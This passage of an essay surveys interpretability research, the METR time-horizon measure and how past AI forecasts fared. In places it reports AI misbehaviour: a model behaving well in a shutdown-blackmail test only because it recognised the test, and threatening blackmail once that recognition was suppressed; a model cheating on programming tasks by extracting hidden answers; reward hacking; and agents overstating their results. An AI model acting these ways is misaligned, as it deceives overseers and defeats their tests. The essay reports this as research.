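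When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes were often active before it began the second line. After a line ending in "grab it", these included features for "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool missed the plan.

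These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The diagrams leave out whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the network moved information from one word to another. Anthropic has since begun to add attention to the diagrams, according to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of the company's papers.

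Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Grouping the features used to take a lot of human time, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do it. The model identified the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Circuit tracing was already known to work on these questions, so the result doesn't show that the method can explain 97% of behaviour.

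### Orbits without gravity

A network can also be very good at a task without the structure researchers expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the true positions, even in systems outside its training data. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

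Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything about gravity from the simulations, which followed Newton's laws. They trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force between a planet and its sun instead of the planet's position. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented forces should have needed very little further training, but this one predicted them badly.

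They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas. One was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

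Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This may read too much into the formulas, because the search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law. The result is better evidence that the network has no consistent law of gravity than that it has a separate law for each of the five samples. It also doesn't conflict with the theorems on world models, which apply only to systems competent at a wide range of goals, because this network had learned only one.

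An orbit can be predicted from its shape as well as from forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on a simplified version of the task and probed them for representations of both the ellipse and the forces. They varied how many past positions a network could use and gave the networks exact coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had instead divided space into 7,000 bins along each axis, and their network had never fully learned which bins were next to each other.

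| Past positions available | Fit of probe for force | Fit of probe for shape of ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A fit of 1 means that a weighted sum of activations gives the quantity exactly. The network given two past positions represented forces, as Newton did. The network given 100 represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate. Judging the networks by their predictions would therefore favor the one with the less Newtonian structure.

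This weakens the conclusion that networks succeed at such tasks through a jumble of tricks, because this network had a compact description of orbits, though not the one researchers first looked for. But Liu and colleagues trained new networks, so their results don't show that the original one contained ellipses. They also used probes without intervening on the networks, so it's unclear whether the networks used the quantities the probes found.

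Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello point to another kind of partial structure. Their networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to fill in the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had retained the information required to predict legal moves and little else. Across five network designs, those that tracked the board better also did better on new tasks about it, such as judging which colour had more discs. Five designs are too few to establish a rule, but this kind of evidence would connect an agent's structure to its future scores.

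### A workspace for intermediate results

Research on larger models has since moved from how they answer single questions towards the parts they use for many tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) reports that Claude models use a small set of activation patterns for silent reasoning. Each pattern corresponds to a word that the model could say later but may never say.

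The company's full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how to find the patterns. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to say the word from its role in any one sentence. They call the set of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical object that records such effects.

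When a Claude model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its internal pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so four separate processes had apparently been using the same stored result.

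The researchers then deleted the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without these patterns, the model still wrote fluently, picked facts out of passages and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote worse summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller intact model.

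The replacements turned four correct answers about France into four correct answers about China, which random damage wouldn't do. This makes them harder to explain by the fragility of multi-step reasoning, which might be the first ability to suffer from any damage. Together, the two kinds of experiment give good evidence that one part of the network supports a broad group of abilities, which correlations between test scores can't show.

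The experiments also showed how a test score can mislead. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it never did so, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the technique but is a much smaller check than repeating the deletion experiment. The patterns show where "spider" is stored, but not how the network gets from "spider" to 8.

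### What researchers can explain so far

The table compares what these studies explain with what they leave out.

| Ability | What researchers have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition in small networks | The full method, confirmed by deleting its parts | A complete account of why training produces one method or another |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Separate paths for size and last digit | How the model recognises a need for addition |
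| Two-step factual questions | The intermediate step and the effect of changing it | How the model stores and retrieves the facts |
| Rhyming | Planned words, in about half the poems studied | What happens in the other half |
| Multi-step reasoning | Where intermediate results are held | How the network computes each step |
| Research mathematics, long programming jobs, learning new games | No step-by-step mechanism in these studies | Nearly everything |

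The abilities in the last row have produced the most striking recent results. Researchers can sometimes read individual concepts while a model does long tasks of this kind, but that is far from explaining how it succeeds. Anthropic wrote in the 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The later work adds important findings but doesn't overturn that statement.

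The pieces could be the beginning of a theory. The last-digit feature works in sums, tables and citations. Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. The J-space is used in a still wider range of tasks. If models reuse parts this heavily, understanding a modest number of parts might explain many abilities. A mechanism can also look messy until somebody finds the right way to describe it, as modular multiplication did.

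The same studies can be read as evidence that broad ability has no compact explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even behind simple answers, and that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" would describe the mechanisms faithfully. The model used several paths at once for almost every prompt they examined. Vafa and colleagues cite studies of Othello and arithmetic that found "bags of heuristics", collections of rough rules with no single method behind them. On this view, there is no general account to find, however many individual behaviours researchers explain.

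Counting mechanisms might help decide between these views. If models mostly reuse parts, the thousandth task that researchers trace should reveal few new mechanisms. If each task depends on its own collection of rules, the number of mechanisms will keep growing almost as fast as the number of tasks. Patel and colleagues have already labelled 1,000 diagrams automatically, to pick out interesting ones for people to examine, so a count on this scale may soon be practical. It could also show that both views are partly right. The way a model stores and shares intermediate results might have a short description, while the facts and routines that produce those results might need a very long one.

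## Using each approach to build and forecast AI

Developers have built very capable AI systems while knowing little about how the finished systems work. They compared versions by their test scores and used training methods that improve a network without anyone designing its internal steps. Forecasters have also relied on scores, usually by extending a trend, although some have used a theory of intelligence to predict what AI could or couldn't do. By late 2026, there are enough results to check both kinds of forecast.

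### How a score becomes a change

In 2021, OpenAI tested a language model on GSM8k, the set of school arithmetic problems that other researchers later checked for memorised answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the model scored 55% and children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The score showed the researchers how well the model did, but to improve it they needed an idea about why it failed. They had already used one such idea to reach 55%. The model wrote its solutions piece by piece and couldn't take back a mistake, so the researchers had it write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best. They estimated that this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

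Developers can also use a score directly as the training objective. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and a program compares each attempt's score with the average. If right attempts score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Developers don't need to know why the right attempts worked. If all eight are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

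Reinforcement learning needs an easy way to check answers. Mathematics and programming provide one, and AI has improved very quickly at both. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

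This kind of training rewards whatever earns the score. Suppose that one attempt out of eight solves a programming task, three find the file with the expected answers and copy them, and four fail. The average score is 0.5 and each successful attempt gets +0.5, so three quarters of the encouragement goes to copying. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in similar ways. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Training on scores is a plausible cause, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat.

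### An agent built from the theory of AIXI

A builder can start from a theory instead. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's framework, is incomputable because it considers every computable environment and evaluates every possible course of action. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness and colleagues replaced both steps with approximations that a computer can run. Legg and Veness later tested the resulting agent, MC-AIXI, against simpler learners.

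MC-AIXI considers only rules that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits. If a rule can look back one bit, it has two possible forms, because it can either use that bit or ignore it. With two bits there are five forms, because a rule can look further back in some cases than in others. With five bits there are 458,330. A technique called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all of them, giving more weight to simpler forms, as AIXI does. The number of forms grows very quickly as rules look further back, but the computation per bit grows only in proportion to how far back they can look.

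The agent chooses an action by sampling possible futures, sampling more often from those that follow actions that have turned out well so far. This is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. The games included noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. In most of the smaller games, the agent came close to the best possible average reward. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and avoid walls and ghosts, but it hadn't learned to chase the ghosts for points after eating a power pill.

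The designer of this agent knows what each part is for and what to change. If the agent can't predict a pattern because the relevant event happened too long ago, the designer can let the rules look further back. But some patterns are hard to express as rules about recent bits. A chair produces very different bits when seen from the front and from the side, and a context tree has no convenient way to represent that both views show the same chair. Neural networks can learn such representations, and the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks.

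### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power later overtook those programs. In chess, the winning method was massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could use unlimited computing power.

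Sutton argued against one kind of structural account of intelligence. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them and to build in only the methods by which a system can discover them for itself.

MC-AIXI is an awkward case for Sutton's lesson. It consists of search and learning, and its designers gave it no knowledge of the games, so the lesson seems to favour it, yet it did not become the basis of modern AI. This suggests that a general method also has to keep improving as computing power grows by many orders of magnitude. In 2011 it would have been hard to tell which methods would do so, which makes the lesson easier to see in hindsight than to use when choosing between two general methods. The successful methods also depend on human design, such as the transformer's attention layers.

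When Ngo spoke to Filan in 2022, he considered it a very open question how much structure developers would have to supply. He said that if researchers know a method as useful as Monte Carlo tree search, they might as well build it in, especially since it seems hard for a network to learn. But he also accepted Sutton's point that most clever innovations don't last.

To produce a capable system through large-scale training, developers choose a network design, collect data, pick an objective, and adjust the parameters for as long as the budget allows. This procedure describes the learner's structure in detail, but developers can follow it without being able to explain how the finished model works. Ngo told Filan that such training is efficient because a single feedback signal shapes all the parts to work together. This may also be why the finished model is hard to analyse part by part, since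 nothing in the process requires each part to have a separate job that a person could recognise.

The recipe works, and scaling laws predict how far the average loss will fall, but it helps much less with particular abilities or faults. A developer can make MC-AIXI look further ahead by increasing the number of simulated futures, but to stop a language model from cheating on programming tasks, they usually have to change the training, run it again and test the result.

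### Measuring AI in hours of human work

A percentage is an inconvenient quantity to forecast, because it can't rise above 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed a measure with no ceiling. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock, and AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. If a task takes a person time t and the agent's horizon is h, the fitted curve has the form

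chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of the task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people. The agent's success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks is an average, and results on individual tasks vary widely. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed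 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length therefore predicts the average much better than it predicts the result on any one task. The demand profiles of Zhou and colleagues might partly explain why results differ between tasks of similar length.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people whose times METR uses have about five years' relevant experience on average, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Leaving out the failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are too long overall, because a contractor who has never seen a project needs longer than someone who works on it every day.

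Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased, and that the tasks are contrived. A program must be able to score them, which leaves little room for judgment. They involve no other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since an agent that couldn't do these tasks would be unlikely to manage the messier ones in real jobs. But success on the contrived tasks is weaker evidence that AI will replace workers than failure would be that it won't.

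The table shows how the estimates have grown. Most come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, but those for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
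| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40), counting cheating as failure |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, the seven-month trend multiplies the horizon by 11 and the four-month trend by 64. Extending each trend ten months from o3 to February 2026 gives a horizon of about 5 hours on the slower trend and about 10 on the faster one. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 favours the faster trend, but the estimate's uncertainty range is wide, with 5 hours right at its edge.

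The measure was already running out of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the longest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures to use in setting an upper limit. In May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had started using a larger suite in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

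The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust and instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR had to examine how the agent succeeded before it could calculate a time horizon, even though the measure is supposed to depend only on whether the agent succeeds.

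Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range could attribute their rapid growth to faster progress in AI when it came from the similar difficulty of the tasks.

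### The same models at work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses to the October figures, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours, well below the 11.3 hours METR had estimated for a model released four months earlier. Extending the curve gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, though two points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

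Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches similar figures, with 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests) and nine minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. Part of this gap arises because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, so a task that counts as one hour inside a company might count as ten hours in METR's suite. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the estimates three or four times too long.

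An agent's success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, so a single time horizon doesn't describe such an agent very well. The trend may be more useful than the level, because in OpenAI's figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

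### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's predictions with what happened. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model already had 53% at the end of 2025. Most other forecasters had expected even less progress than he did.

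Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb. On an S-shaped curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal amounts. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% raises them by less than a quarter. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year will therefore forecast far too low a score.

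Some forecasts from scores were closer. In a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Those forecasts were for only about a year ahead. Todd's was for 16 months ahead, and models passed it in less than five months.

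Forecasters did worst at predicting discoveries. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to do original work. In mathematics, high scores predicted original work better than he had thought.

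Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so those who underestimated AI's scores didn't necessarily misjudge its economic effects.

### When the task was to invent a method

The gap that Todd expected did appear in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to devise a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes.

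The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a model's score from 50 to 60, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already had information about that method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent one.

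Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same problem and budget would probably also have failed, and nobody knows how many unsuccessful ideas preceded the published one. The experiment also covers only one invention. But it does show that a forecaster couldn't safely infer from these models' high programming scores that they could do a research project from beginning to end.

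METR found a similar weakness when it added more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the difficulty for forecasters. As models master the tasks a program can score, the remaining tasks need human judges, who are slower and disagree more.

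### Ngo on language models, code and mathematics

Some people have based predictions on ideas about how intelligence works rather than on trends in scores. These predictions are harder to check because they often depend on words that nobody has defined precisely.

In the 2020 comments on *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo said he would be surprised if a language model was good at code and mathematics before there was agentic AGI, meaning general AI that pursues goals over time. The idea is reasonable because long proofs and large programs seem to need planning, and a system that can plan that well should also be able to act on its plans.

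In 2023 OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. But its time horizon on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people, was only four minutes, and hardly anyone would have called it an agentic AGI.

If "good" means good enough for research, Ngo's expectation looks much better. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model it had tried on about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The results included solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). By then, language models were also working as agents for hours at a time. People still disagree about whether those agents count as AGI, which determines whether mathematics of this quality arrived before agentic AGI.

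Ngo's predictions to Filan about methods have held up better. In 2022 he said that "neural networks seem like they're here to stay", as did reinforcement learning. He also thought that explicit reasoning might not need a new architecture. Developers have since trained language models to produce long, explicit reasoning by using further reinforcement learning, though one such example was enough to confirm so limited a claim. On when AGI will arrive, he mostly deferred to a report with a median date of around 2045 or 2050, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

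### LeCun on what text can't teach

LeCun has made much firmer predictions. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this. He predicted that however powerful a system trained on text became, even a "GPT-5000", it was "never going to learn about this".

Within about a year, language models trained only on text were answering the question correctly. LeCun's example was on the internet by then, so a model might have read the answer, but models also handle countless variations that nobody has published. The prediction was about a whole kind of knowledge, and it failed on any natural reading. Learning from text alone could still be a very inefficient way to understand the physical world, as LeCun claimed more broadly, and modern models also train on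 images.

In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical argument that language models like those of the time were "doomed". Such a model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer of 100,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no errors. LeCun said that this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

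OpenAI's mathematics results are hard to reconcile with the argument, because its model used an average of about three hours' worth of computing per solution. The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models trained to reason at length often notice an error and go back, so a long answer is sometimes more reliable than a short one. OpenAI's researchers had identified the same weakness in 2021 and worked around it by choosing among 100 attempts.

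LeCun could reply that reinforcement learning, tools and automatic checkers amount to a redesign. But the core of these systems still generates one token at a time, so counting them as redesigned would leave very little of his original warning. His 2023 remark that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI is harder to judge, because it includes no deadline or definition of human-level, and a future system could combine a language model with the kind of world model he favours.

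### Yudkowsky on abilities that arrive together

Yudkowsky expects ability in one domain to bring ability in others, because very different tasks share subproblems. The breadth of recent models is good evidence for this. A single internal model at OpenAI solved problems in number theory, algebraic geometry, graph theory and the theory of computation. But the models' abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's coding agents are three times as likely to succeed at monitoring a training run as at writing code to serve a model, though both tasks are part of the same business. METR's staff found no use for the tests that public models designed. Yudkowsky never specified how far one ability could exceed the others, so both his supporters and his critics can cite these results.

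He has been more explicit about the limits of particular methods. In March 2023 he told Fridman that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to". He couldn't tell from his theory how far this way of building AI would go, and Sutton's lesson would have been a better guide.

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements did lead to a testable forecast. He expected AI progress to come in larger jumps than Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, did. In late 2021 and early 2022 they looked for a question on which their forecasts would differ, and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

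Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour him by about two to one. This is modest evidence, because both of them thought the event unlikely and a single result can't show whether progress generally comes in jumps. To get even this evidence, they had to turn their disagreement about how AI develops into a prediction about a test score.
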